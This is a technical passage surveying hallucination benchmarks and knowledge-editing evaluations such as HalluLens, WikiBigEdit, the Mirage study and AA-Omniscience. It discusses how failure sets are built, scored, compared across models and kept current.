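Methods that teach a model to abstain also need to be tested on known facts, because a model that always replies "I don't know" has no hallucinations on a set of failures. *HalluLens* uses questions from Wikipedia, which a large model has very probably seen in training, and counts any refusal as a fault. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct refused 57% of these questions and GPT-4o refused 4%. The Llama model gave false answers to only about 12% of all the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, but it also gave fewer correct answers (32% against 53%), and a set of failures would not show that loss.

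For an editing method, known facts show what the repair has damaged. If f is the share of the pool that the model failed, e the share of failures that the method repairs, and d the share of known facts that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = f × e − (1 − f) × d

With e = 60% and d = 5%, a model that failed 66% of the pool gains about 38 points. A model that failed 10% gains only 1.5 points, and if d rises to 7%, the edits slightly lower its score. Researchers therefore have to measure d more precisely for better models.

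HalluEditBench's locality questions don't quite measure d, because they are scored on whether an answer stays the same, not on whether it is right. A method therefore loses points if it happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Using only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit would fix this.

One right answer isn't enough to call a fact known. In the earlier example of 1,000 facts, the model gets 560 right on the first try, but only 487 of those right again on the second. If all 560 counted as known, a method that did nothing would seem to have erased 13% of them. Using the HighlyKnown facts described earlier avoids most of this problem.

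### WikiBigEdit: half a million real changes

WikiBigEdit tests model editing without first removing the questions a model already answers correctly. Thede and colleagues divided its questions about changes to Wikidata into eight batches, which are used to edit a model one after another. Before any edits, five models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters failed 82% of the questions on average, so removing the ones they answered correctly would have cut the set by less than a fifth on average.

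Each changed fact comes with a question about a similar fact that the edit should not change. Other questions reword the original or ask it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Two-step questions combine two changed facts, such as "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" (Apple, which makes the iPod).

The editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits to Llama-2-7b. WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some of the model's weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the pre-editing level within 10,000 edits.

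An unfiltered set can distinguish losing the edits from ruining the model. WISE lost its edits but still gave about as many right answers as the original model, while ROME and MEMIT ruined the model. On a set of failures, the original model scores 0%, so both outcomes would give scores near zero.

Two simpler approaches worked better. One stored every new question and answer in a searchable memory and added the two closest matches to the prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions because the memory contained those exact questions. It also reached 78.64% on reworded questions and 66.16% on questions in a character's voice. It barely helped with two-step questions because the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time.

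The other approach, fine-tuning with LoRA, worked for roughly the first 100,000 questions. After that, the model increasingly forgot what it had learned. Blending the matrices LoRA added from successive batches prevented most of the forgetting.

### The Mirage study: a thousand edits in a row

*The Mirage of Model Editing* tests only on items that the model already gets wrong. Yang and colleagues found that six editing methods repaired an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's failures, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The average rises to 52% without GRACE, which scored near zero, and WISE, which scored 21.6%.

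As the comparison with ZsRE showed, most of the gap comes from how researchers score replies. A further experiment with 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b isolates the effect of where the tester cuts off the reply. With no instructions in the prompt, FT-M scored 100% when the tester cut off the reply at the length of the gold answer, and 20.2% when the model could write until it stopped by itself. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one began with the correct "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the difference, with scores of 75.1% and 52.8% respectively.

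Those tests made one edit at a time to a fresh copy of the model. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, using questions that all three of their models had failed. The table averages the results over the three models, with free answers:

| Method | Failures still repaired after 1,000 edits | Answers kept on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| WISE | 10.9% | 9.7% |
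| GRACE | 1.8% | 100% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% |

FT-M repaired by far the most failures, but it also changed more than 90% of the answers to unrelated questions, so nobody would want to use the edited model. GRACE did no such damage, but it repaired almost nothing.

MEMIT did better with larger groups of edits and best with all 1,000 at once, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. No method tested with grouped edits on Llama-3-8b reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

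WikiBigEdit and the Mirage study both show that editing methods which look good when tested one edit at a time fail over long runs of edits. WikiBigEdit tests whether a model can be kept up to date with a changing database, and many of its questions are about facts the model could not have learned. The Mirage study tests repairs of known errors, which is closer to the purpose of HalluEditBench.

### What current models still miss

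The best model that Wei and colleagues (2024) tested answered 42.7% of SimpleQA correctly. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The newest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist facts from fields such as law, medicine and software. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used 6,000 questions that they had screened for difficulty against models from many companies, and told each model to answer only if it was confident. The best accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. GPT-5.5 raised it to 57% during 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. By the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 68% on a harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

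Accuracy alone doesn't predict how many hallucinations a builder can collect, because models differ in how often they abstain. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

false answers / (false answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This is the share of false answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all questions. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, so one can also work out how often newer models gave false answers. Fable 5.1 scored 46, so about 22% of its answers were false. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, which gives an accuracy of about 59% and false answers to 4.6% of the questions.

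Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, yet a builder would collect almost five times fewer hallucinations from it. The table shows how many questions each model would need for a set of 2,000 false answers, the size of HalluEditBench's set for one model:

| Model and questions | False answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AA-Omniscience | 49% | 4,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 22% | 9,100 |
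| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 4.6% | 43,000 |
| A model with 1% false answers on common facts | 1% | 200,000 |

The last row is a plausible assumption, because the other rows come from questions chosen because they are hard for models, and current models should miss far fewer facts about famous people or large countries. A builder would need more questions than the total number of triples Huang and colleagues collected. Grading 200,000 replies would cost only about $160 at the price mentioned earlier, so the main obstacles are finding that many clean triples and removing label errors, which could easily outnumber the model's actual failures.

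Most builders will probably use obscure facts, because the model gets more of them wrong and so more pass the filter. Such a set can still test an editing method, but it won't represent the questions people usually ask.

Another way to raise the yield is to forbid abstentions. Since August 2026, the research group Epoch AI has instructed models not to abstain in its own runs of the test by Haas and colleagues. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. The instruction makes sense for measuring what models know, but it harms a hallucination set because it turns abstentions into forced guesses.

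### How the sets age

A set of failures applies only to one version of one model. When the developer replaces that version, the 0% no longer holds, and researchers have to run the filter again. Most of the editing research described here uses Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, partly because researchers can download them and change their weights. The sets are still valid for those models, but a method that repairs a small model's missing facts may not help a current model that has the fact and fails to recall it.

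Shared test sets also become outdated as models improve. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Scores from before that date can't be compared with later ones. Scores from before and after Epoch AI changed the instructions can't be compared either, and Epoch AI retired the older results.

Published questions can also end up in training data, as Epoch AI suspects happened with SimpleQA Verified and the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A builder can test for this by keeping part of the set private and comparing scores on the private and public parts. On AA-Omniscience, the two scores differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models, which gave no sign of widespread leakage. For a failure set, both parts have to come from the same filter run, or a difference in difficulty could look like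 a leak.

*HalluLens* generates 5,000 new questions for every evaluation. A model's results varied by only about one percentage point over three runs, so the scores stay comparable even though the questions change. Refreshing a failure set takes more work, because each new batch needs repeated questioning and a check for label errors as well as the filter.
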